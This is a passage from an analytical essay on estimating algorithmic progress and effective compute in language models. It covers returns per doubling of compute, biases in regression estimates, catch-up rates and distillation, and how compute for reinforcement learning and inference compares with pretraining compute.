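so algorithms get the credit for whatever growth remains after compute has had its share. Whitfill and colleagues got their 3.5-fold figure this way. The table shows how the answer moves with γ if the horizon grows by 1.22 a year and compute by 1.43, both in natural logarithms (all figures are arithmetic).

| γ | Growth of effective compute per year | Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Algorithms' share of the growth |
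|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 33× | 8× | 59% |
| 0.454 | 15× | 3.5× | 47% |
| 0.60 | 7.6× | 1.8× | 30% |

If γ were 0.85, compute alone would explain the whole trend. Because γ is in the denominator, underestimating it distorts the result more than overestimating it by the same amount. This helps explain why Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval, 1.9-fold to 37-fold, extends much further above 3.5 than below it.

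The estimate also depends on how fast the horizon grows. Growth of 1.22 natural-log units a year is 3.4-fold, but the 0.55 units a year on Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability scale is 7.6-fold by their own conversion. At that faster rate, a γ of 0.454 implies algorithmic progress of about 21-fold a year, and a γ of 0.62, the value derived from their scale, implies about 6-fold (arithmetic). Combining a γ from 2024 models with a steeper recent trend therefore gives very rapid algorithmic progress, even if the trend steepened because γ changed.

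Because g_A is a remainder, it also includes everything the formula leaves out, such as better training data, training after pretraining, and any error in the estimated growth of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" for this reason, and suggests that better data may account for most of it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10-fold a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs are too similar to make that believable, but developers have also moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and partly machine-written data.

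### How the choice of models moves the slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the rate in several ways, all of which required k and Δb, the yearly rise in b. The term b is the part of capability that compute doesn't explain. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

| Method | k | Rise in b per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Range | ECI points per doubling of compute (arithmetic) |
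|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within model families | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× | 1–50× | 2.7 |
| All models pooled, most capable models | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× | 3.5 |
| All models pooled, most efficient models | 0.22 | 0.27 | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× | 3.5 |
| Regression on compute and date | 0.12 (arithmetic) | 0.37 | 20× | 7–40× | 2.0 |

The range for model families is so wide mainly because k differs between families. Llama 2's slope implies 4-fold progress a year and Llama 3.1's implies 20-fold. The result also depends on which models one tracks. The 6-fold figure comes from tracking the most capable models at each date. When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead tracked the models with the highest b, those that got the most out of their compute, the family slopes gave 9-fold.

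Pooling means drawing one line of capability against compute through every model with a compute estimate. It uses far more data than three families do, but it credits compute with some of the work of better methods. Suppose a developer trains one model and then, two years later, another with 17.6 times the compute. If k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year, the extra compute adds 0.48 units of capability and the better methods add 0.59. A line through the two models assigns all 1.07 units to compute and gives a k of 0.38, more than twice the true value (arithmetic). In general,

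pooled slope = k + Cov(b, ln F) / Var(ln F)

where F is training compute. The second term is positive whenever models with more compute also tend to have better methods. The actual pooled slope is only 0.22, probably because the data include many small, recent models, which weaken the link between compute and date. Ho, Denain and colleagues expected this bias and regard the pooled estimate of algorithmic progress as too low.

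The obvious remedy is to add release date to the regression alongside compute, to account for improvements in methods. This changes the estimate of algorithmic progress from slow to very fast, at 20-fold a year, and cuts the implied k, the estimated return per doubling, by more than 40%, to about 0.12.

Errors in the compute estimates could produce much of that swing. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to guess it. Such errors spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their capability, which flattens the fitted line. If the errors are random, the estimated slope equals the true slope multiplied by

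Var(ln F) / (Var(ln F) + Var(error))

If true compute typically varies between models by a factor of ten and estimates of it are typically off by a factor of three, the estimated slope shrinks to 81% of its true value, from 0.168 to 0.137.

Including the date makes the problem worse, because the date explains some of the real variation in compute but none of the errors. In a calculation with invented error sizes, if the date explains half of the real variation, the slope falls to 69% of its true value, or about 0.115. The regression then attributes the missing effect of compute to the date, so the apparent rise in b goes from 0.30 to 0.37 a year. A true rate of 6-fold would look like 25-fold, which is uncomfortably close to what the regression found. Slopes within open families should be less affected, since developers usually publish the numbers of parameters and training tokens needed to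 calculate compute.

### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

Another weakness of a regression on date is that it treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. The most widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), makes this assumption. The paper fitted pretraining loss to model size, data and release date, and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates this as a 2.83-fold improvement a year. With updated data, Epoch AI's table gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

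Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds a term for how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average of their time. In a simplified version with data D as the only input, loss L follows

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year·t − β·ε

where t is the date, B is a constant and ε is the developer's advantage, which the regression cannot see. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so an estimate of β that is too low makes progress look too fast. That happens if developers with better methods use less data, perhaps because they can lead the field without it. If the best developers also have the most data, β comes out too high and progress looks too slow.

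Both stories are plausible, and the bias could be large in either direction. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact sizes of these biases depend on how much he let developers' methods differ.

Some evidence suggests that the real bias exaggerates progress. Training experiments with fixed algorithms put β at about 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' regression put it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means the regression overstates the growth rate ninefold. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine would reduce 3-fold progress a year to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models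 in their data. In Epoch AI's article, a researcher who worked on the original estimate accepts that the objection could be devastating.

Whitfill and colleagues note that their 3.5-fold estimate closely matches the older one by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. But the newer estimate includes gains from training after pretraining, while the older one covers pretraining alone. If both were right, later training would have added very little to the task horizon, which is hard to believe after the arrival of reasoning models. More likely, at least one of the estimates is inaccurate, or the pace of progress changed between the periods they cover.

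Whitfill prefers experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Otherwise, researchers could look for something that changed a developer's compute but not its methods, such as a delayed shipment of chips. Model families come closest to such an experiment in the public data, which is a good reason to rely on their slopes despite the small number of models.

### Catching up is different from leading

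The fastest estimates instead measure how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published an estimate of this catch-up rate, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it selects every model that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to those models' training compute over time.

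The median slope across the levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, was 57-fold. These estimates rest on very few models per level, and at one level the fitted rate was 30,000-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried nearly the same method on their capability scale and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They point to GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The difference probably arose because xAI used compute less efficiently than OpenAI, but treating it as a monthly trend would imply progress of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, a year.

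A developer who is catching up knows that the capability is possible and may know how others reached it. Most importantly, the developer can use an existing "teacher" model to help train a smaller "student", a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. This would usually be counted as a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but including the teacher's compute brings the total to 103% of the original, so the first student saves no compute. Synthetic data (training text written by other models) also makes efficiency gains look too large when researchers leave out the compute used to produce it.

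Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond the best teacher model. A developer who has trained models with up to 10²⁵ FLOP cannot distil them to reach a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasts of the frontier should therefore leave most gains from distillation out of effective compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, and including them lowered it only from 6-fold to 5-fold. This suggests that distillation doesn't drive their result, but the test is weak because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Even a leading model may have been trained partly on another model's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues think OpenAI's o3 might have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

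The catch-up rate is the relevant one for policy on who can build dangerous systems. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It warns that this decline would eventually put dangerous models within reach of small, unmonitored clusters. Compounded over three years, the low estimate reduces the compute needed to 1/27 of its starting level, and the high estimate reduces it to about 1/200,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much narrower range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, taken from a 2024 study.

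Even catch-up can be slow over long periods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post, examines nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's performance at 1/600 of the cost. Over the seven years since GPT-2, that is a 2.5-fold improvement per year, including cheaper hardware. If chips gave 49% more performance per dollar each year, dividing out that gain leaves about a 37-fold improvement from better methods, or 1.7-fold a year. At 3-fold a year, better methods would have given about a 2,200-fold improvement over the same period.

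One example isn't enough to establish the rate, and changes in rental prices or chip use may distort a comparison of costs. But the example does show that multiplying yearly rates can mislead. A rate measured on one year's models reflects savings at that year's level of capability, and many of the methods behind it may do little for a model as weak as GPT-2. If so, multiplying the rates of successive years would greatly overstate the savings for such a model.

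Forecasters who have weighed this evidence still disagree. Epoch AI's article gives 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, but notes that the guess might be different on another day. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates about 4.5-fold and attributes roughly half of overall progress to software. MIRI's overall guess for catch-up is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

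### Is effective compute circular?

Critics can object that effective compute is circular because any rise in capability at a given amount of training compute counts as a rise in effective compute, so effective compute cannot explain the rise in capability. The remainder formula is vulnerable to this objection because it infers algorithmic progress from the growth that this progress is meant to explain.

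Effective compute is no longer a circular concept when researchers measure the multiplier on one thing and use it to predict another. Ruan and colleagues converted ability scores into Llama 2 compute, and those scores helped them predict performance on other tasks. A multiplier from small training experiments could likewise predict how a large model will perform before anyone tests it. The concept also implies that model families follow parallel lines, which Llama and Qwen roughly did in Whitfill and colleagues' test.

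The replies work less well when the multiplier depends on the test. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises this problem for any definition based on reaching a set level of performance. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the advantage of early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a 10-fold saving in training compute on tests such as GPQA and MATH. But the advantage was far larger on Sinha and colleagues' running sums, where DeepSeek's R1 needed written reasoning to get past 100 additions in one turn. Nobody knows how much extra pretraining would let a model do 100 additions without writing anything down, and perhaps no amount would.

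If no amount of compute would have been enough to produce a capability with the older methods, the multiplier is infinite, and effective compute has no meaningful value for that capability. The sceptical post similarly argues that reinforcement learning and the ability to handle images are advances that can't really be expressed as gains in efficiency.

The multiplier also depends on which method is the reference. Suppose an old method gains 0.12 capability units per doubling of compute and a new one gains 0.24. An improvement of 1.2 units takes ten doublings with the old method, or about 1,000 times the compute, but five with the new one, or 32 times. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who uses one method to measure growth in effective compute and the other for the gain per doubling will be off by a factor of two in the predicted gain.

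This also matters for regulation. The multiplier used to calculate effective FLOP has to be estimated from tests of what models can do. Where good tests exist, a regulator could set a capability threshold directly on their results, without converting them into FLOP. In a short post arguing against effective FLOP, Thomas Larsen explains that it is appealing because compute is a natural unit for such thresholds and the multiplier is meant to correct it for better algorithms.

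## Has the return stayed the same across model generations?

The estimates of k and γ come from open models released by 2024. Leading models have since improved much faster, with no matching jump in published figures for training compute. Epoch AI's trend line for the non-reasoning models that topped the ECI when they came out, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6 points a year. Its line for the leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, rises 14 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The reasoning line also starts about 4.7 points above the other, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate (arithmetic).

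Growth in task horizons has sped up as well. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts more recent growth at tenfold a year, which works out to a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's own fit to models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months. Four months is a fair round figure, although METR's tasks cannot reliably measure the newest models.

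### When did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by fitting each to earlier models and checking its predictions for the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the task horizon and an index of mathematics tests, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape of the change is uncertain.

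A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures, which did accelerate, focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so progress in other areas may have sped up less.

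Reasoning models don't fully explain the timing of the acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places the break in April 2024, when growth at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year, though its detection method also found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI later put the ECI's break in the same month and the METR time horizon's in October 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, between the two, in September. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* adds that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend.

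The scores behind the 6-point average support that doubt. In February 2024, Claude 3 Opus took the lead with 126.5, barely above the 126.2 that GPT-4 had reached almost a year earlier. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 had reached 137.6. The average therefore combines a nearly flat year with one in which non-reasoning models gained 11 points. The flat year may partly reflect how long GPT-4's rivals took to catch up.

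### What the faster trend requires

A steeper line against release dates could mean that each doubling of effective compute adds more capability, or that effective compute is growing faster. In the identity g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A), a four-month doubling time means three horizon doublings a year, and a rise in any of the three terms on the right could account for the increase. The table changes one term at a time, except in the last row, and all its figures are calculated from the identity.

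| Explanation | γ | Training compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier worked example | 0.454 | 4.2× | 3.5× | 6.8 months |
| Faster algorithmic progress | 0.454 | 4.2× | 23× | 4 months |
| Higher return per doubling | 0.77 | 4.2× | 3.5× | 4 months |
| Compute the estimates leave out | 0.454 | 28× | 3.5× | 4 months |
| Higher return and faster algorithms | 0.62 | 4.2× | 6.8× | 4 months |

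The last row uses a γ of 0.62, the higher of the two estimates from model families. With that value, the required algorithmic progress is close to the 6-fold a year that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated. The recent trend is therefore hard to explain if γ is 0.454 but not if it is 0.62, which the data from before 2025 did not rule out.

Other inputs widen the gap. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that training compute will grow 3.5-fold a year and puts algorithmic progress at about 4.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives about four doublings of effective compute a year, so γ would have to be about 0.75 for the horizon to double every four months.

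The 4.2-fold growth rate describes the largest training runs, but the largest models are not always the most capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Threefold growth in that time is 1.55-fold a year. At that rate, a four-month doubling time would require about 63-fold algorithmic progress a year if γ is 0.454, or a γ of 1.2 if algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year (arithmetic).

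Both extremes are hard to believe. Reinforcement learning and the long answers that reasoning models write are the obvious candidates for missing compute, and both grew quickly in this period.

A constant return doesn't fit the ECI in either period. The worked example's 3.89 doublings of effective compute a year, at 2.7 points each, should add 10.5 points a year, which is more than the non-reasoning trend and less than the reasoning trend. To match both trends with the same inputs, the return would have to be 1.5 points per doubling in the first period and 3.6 in the second. More likely, the inputs also changed, since compute and methods rarely improve at a steady rate over one or two years.

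### Do old limits hold for newer models?

A more direct test is to compare the scores of models from successive periods at the same level of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* did this for open models using its upper limit, the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. The first of its four periods ran up to June 2024, and the others lasted a quarter each. Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared periods only at levels of compute that both covered.

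| Test | What it covers | Did the old limit hold? |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied, difficult reasoning problems | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | Yes |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | Yes |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Mostly, with some movement early on |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | No, newer models exceeded it |

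A limit counted as holding if the share of newer models above it stayed within two percentage points of 2%, which is a lenient test over a single quarter. If methods became 3.5 times as efficient each year, three months of progress would be equivalent to using only 1.37 times as much compute (3.5^0.25), which could easily go unnoticed.

In a longer and more informative check, the team tested another 2,400 open models, released from April 2024 to March 2026, that were not on the public leaderboard. On most tests, the best scores were still below the old limits, with mathematics again the main exception. So the compute that open models need to reach a given score on the knowledge-heavy tests seems to have fallen slowly.

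Post-training explains part of the difference. Models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the limit for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so later training could raise those two scores much more.

The limit on mathematics scores rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute, with little sign of a general rise for those with less. Each doubling of compute therefore came to add more points. A separate model of scores by size and date also suggests that the effect of size grew, with the coefficient for size rising from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH Level 5 and from zero to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro.

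Those coefficients deserve some caution because size is a rough measure of compute and the early estimates seem poor. A value of zero would mean that larger models once had no advantage on MMLU-Pro. The same statistical model produced the steep rise in small models' scores on MATH Level 5, which seems to contradict the finding that little changed at low compute. The two results are compatible if developers trained the newer small models on far more text, which would put them at higher levels of compute.

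Memorised answers could also raise mathematics scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared 90 models' scores on the 2025 AIME competition with their scores on an older test, MATH-500. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). This check covers only one competition, so some memorisation remains possible.

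### How a better method can change the slope

In Ho, Denain and colleagues' formula, C = k·ln(F) + b, better algorithms raise b but leave k fixed. If they also raised k, the compute needed for a given capability could fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

Suppose, for example, that existing methods gain 2.7 ECI points per doubling of compute. One new method adds five points at every scale. Another scores the same as existing methods at 10²⁴ FLOP but gains 3.6 points per doubling. The table shows how many times more compute existing methods would need to match each new method.

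| Training compute (FLOP) | Method that adds five points | Method with a steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3.6× | 0.46× |
| 10²⁴ | 3.6× | 1× |
| 10²⁵ | 3.6× | 2.2× |
| 10²⁶ | 3.6× | 4.6× |
| 10²⁷ | 3.6× | 10× |

A developer who tested both methods at 10²³ FLOP would reject the one with the steeper scaling curve, even though it performs better at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The best evidence that real methods can behave like this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Researchers at MIT trained small language models with transformers, the design behind nearly all current systems, and with LSTMs, the leading design before 2017. If the old method's reducible loss is K·C^(−a) and the new one's is K′·C^(−a′), where C is again training compute, then setting the two equal gives

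C_old / C_new = (K/K′)^(1/a) · C_new^(a′/a − 1)

When the exponents are equal, the second factor is one and the new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. When a′ is larger, the share saved grows with scale.

At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. With the transformer's measured exponent of 0.093, these ratios imply that the transformer's exponent is about 1.4 times the LSTM's. Each doubling of the transformer's compute therefore lowers reducible loss by the same factor as about 1.4 doublings of the LSTM's. A forecaster who measures effective compute against LSTMs would count the extra 0.4 doublings as algorithmic progress, even if algorithms had not improved since the transformer.

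The choice of reference can therefore determine whether there appears to be any progress. The MIT team considers a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates only part of the model for each token. As the models get larger, their algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant, at a factor of two, relative to ordinary transformers.

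Most of the improvements the team tested behaved like the method that adds a fixed number of points. A modern transformer had almost the same exponent as one without several of the refinements made since 2017. At small scale, combining all the tested improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 the team got by multiplying the separate gains.

When the researchers extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and the later correction to the balance between model size and data. Epoch AI similarly suggests that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a handful of such methods.

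The extrapolation is long, since none of the team's models had more than 29 million parameters and the 2023 figure refers to runs of about 10²² FLOP. The researchers also acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, and there is little earlier work on how LSTMs scale. Still, the experiment suggests it isn't safe to assume a fixed slope across major changes in method.

Data can change the slope too. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compared the effects of newer training text and newer model designs from the GPT-2 era onward. On what the article calls a naive reading, better data engineering accounts for most of the gains from 2019 to 2024. But better data doesn't necessarily help more at larger scales. Redwood Research points out that once developers can pick out the best text, adding more text no longer brings in good material they had missed. Good filtering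 would then raise scores at every scale but reduce the gain from the next doubling.

The available family slopes show no sign of a rising return. In Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimates, k went from 0.18 to 0.20, then to 0.12, across Meta's first three Llama generations. On Epoch AI's current index, the return also falls with size within Llama 3.1. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 10.1 points, or 3.2 per doubling of compute, but going from 70 to 405 billion adds only 3.5, or 1.4 per doubling. Correcting for the overtraining of the smaller models, as in the earlier work on horizons, changes the gains per doubling to about 2.1 and 1.1 (arithmetic).

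The scores are uncertain by several points, so the decline may be partly noise. If the return did rise after 2024, the most likely cause is newer training methods that these families did not use.

### What GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 reveal

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it looked like a test of whether larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates that it used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Many users were disappointed. The model scored below o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much to use, and within two months OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5.

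To estimate the effect of the extra compute, the article fitted benchmark scores against pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so their methods should be similar. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the resulting trend. On this reading, the return had not fallen, and GPT-4.5 disappointed people because OpenAI had released so many improved models since GPT-4. A reader objected in the comments that post-training had also become more effective and perhaps more focused on the tests, which makes the gain from pretraining hard to isolate without access to the base models.

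Comparing GPT-4.5 with the first GPT-4 on the ECI cannot settle whether the return fell. GPT-4.5 scores 11.4 points higher. A tenfold increase in compute should add 9.0 points at 2.7 per doubling, so the gain is larger than expected if compute is the only input. But if methods also improved 3.5-fold a year over the almost two years between the models, effective compute rose by nearly seven doublings, and the gain works out to only 1.7 points per doubling. GPT-4's score is also so uncertain that the true gain could be anywhere from about 5 to 19 points.

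There are reasons to think the return has fallen. Redwood Research cites reports that developers were running out of good training text, and says the public evidence is also consistent with low returns on text of reasonable quality. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which came from the two largest pretraining runs Redwood knew of at the time, did not seem dramatically better than models trained with much less compute.

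Poor use of a larger training run could also make the return look lower. Redwood Research suspects that OpenAI didn't apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively, because doing so is inconvenient with such a large model. Grok 3 was probably smaller than is compute-optimal, which would have reduced its gain, and xAI's methods may have been behind those of its rivals. If so, a well-executed run would have brought a higher return than these models show.

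OpenAI had also found ways to improve its models with less compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 12.4 points above GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its final training run probably used less compute. Most earlier language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In late 2024, developers found that tripling post-training compute could help at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

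Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough figures for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training, it could have used the new techniques to reach the same overall performance with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training data and time when competition was intense. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw that as a disaster.

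A model from another developer supports this explanation. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that Kimi K2, an open Chinese model without built-in reasoning, used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Kimi K2 came out less than five months later and scored three points higher on the ECI. At 2.7 points per doubling, using 100 times less compute should have lowered its score by about 18 points. Its developer may have learned from stronger models, so this is better evidence of how much compute it takes to catch up than of progress at the frontier.

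Of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the one trained with more compute scored lower. The two models differ in far more than compute, so this is not evidence that compute makes models worse, but it does show why forecasters should not estimate the return by comparing successive flagship models. The evidence fits a return to pretraining that was still positive, though possibly lower than before, while spending on later training was temporarily much more attractive.

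That advantage cannot last at the same rate. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute for later training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and could hardly keep growing that fast for much more than a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason. The ECI showed no slowdown by June 2026. It rose at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (arithmetic).

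### What is missing for the closed models of 2026

To estimate the return for current leading models, researchers would need to know how much compute went into pretraining and how much into later stages, and they would need a way to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Developers of closed models generally publish neither the compute figures nor the information needed to separate the two effects. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but without a reliable compute figure, researchers couldn't estimate the return for such a model even if it scored highly.

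GPT-5.6 could in principle be used to estimate the return per doubling, because OpenAI released three versions of it on the same day in July 2026. Epoch AI scores Sol at 161.1, Terra at 158.9 and Luna at 156.2. At 2.7 points per doubling, the gap between Sol and Luna would correspond to about 3.5 times the effective compute. But the gap in pretraining compute could be quite different if OpenAI trained the weaker versions on outputs from the strongest, or gave each version a different amount of reinforcement learning.

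Using open models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on the same day, and the small version scored 1.4 points higher, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, and an updated version scored 155.2 in August. If DeepSeek kept the same base model, the later training alone added 6 points, about the gain expected from two doublings of compute. Slopes within model families were informative in 2024 because size and pretraining explained most of the differences between versions, but that may no longer be true.

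METR saw internal compute data at Anthropic for its October 2026 assessment. Globaia reports that METR based its benchmark trend on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and got a higher figure than the one Anthropic published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot recompute that trend from public scores, and they lack the compute figures to turn it into a return per doubling of compute.

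## How should compute for reinforcement learning and for answering be counted?

Before reasoning models, one compute figure described a language model fairly well because nearly all of the compute went to pretraining. Forecasters now need separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. Inference compute is what a model uses each time it answers, so it grows with the length of the model's reasoning. Increasing any of the three can raise benchmark scores, but the gain from a doubling differs among them.

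Developers pay for pretraining and reinforcement learning once, but they pay for inference every time the model answers. If a model has to write 30 times as many tokens to reach a given score, each answer at that level costs about 30 times as much to generate, and spreading the training cost over more customers doesn't reduce that.

RL began as a tiny part of total training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. If RL compute rose tenfold from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's level while pretraining compute stayed the same, total training compute would increase by only about a third, so a single total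 can hide most of the growth in RL.

### Ord's exchange rates

In October 2025 Toby Ord tried to estimate how much RL compute and how much inference compute it takes to get the same improvement. His main evidence was two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, both on logarithmic scales. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord reads each axis as covering a hundredfold range.

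Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Ten times more RL compute raises the score about as much as three times more inference compute.

Ord checked this against a later chart from the launch of o3, on which the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. That works out to 4.7 points per doubling, close to the 5.0 on the o1 chart. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which used about ten times as much RL compute. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 looks similar on two other benchmarks, but this is a weaker check because Ord had no separate figure for GPT-5's RL compute.

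To compare inference with pretraining, he relied on Epoch AI and on a 2021 paper by Andy Jones about programs that play board games. Both suggest that matching the gain from 100 times more training takes roughly 1,000 times more inference. That gain is about the size of a step from one GPT generation to the next, and the two exchange rates together imply that matching it with RL would take a millionfold increase.

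The table converts these rates into doublings. Its last two columns are calculated, and the ECI points are based on the earlier estimate, from model families, of 2.7 points per doubling.

| Kind of compute | Increase for the same gain | Doublings to match one doubling of pretraining | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100× | 1 | 2.7 |
| Inference | 1,000× | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| RL | 1,000,000× | 3 | 0.9 |

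These are rough numbers, read from a few company charts and one set of mathematics problems. The RL line may also include some of the gain from inference, because models often write longer answers as RL continues. Ord thinks that RL made the first reasoning models notably better at a fixed answer length, but that most of their improvement came from being able to reason at much greater length.

Readers challenged several parts of Ord's argument. One pointed out that xAI's chart for Grok 4 seems to show as much compute going into RL as into pretraining, but that it has no numbers either. The same reader noted that xAI may use RL less efficiently than its rivals. These points weaken Ord's claim that cheap growth in RL was nearly over, but they don't affect the slopes, which come from OpenAI.

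Another reader disputed that pretraining had stalled, since GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Ord replied that benchmarks are replaced too quickly to settle the question, and that he had expected so much more compute to bring more than a gain of about half the scale on one benchmark. He accepts that loss may still be falling on trend, but argues that a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep improving its predictions but not its practical abilities.

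A third objection was that RL for language models is young, so the poor slope may reflect immature methods. The reader who raised it cited experiments by Khatri and colleagues.

### What sets the ceiling and the slope

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. The average pass rate R followed an S-curve:

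R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

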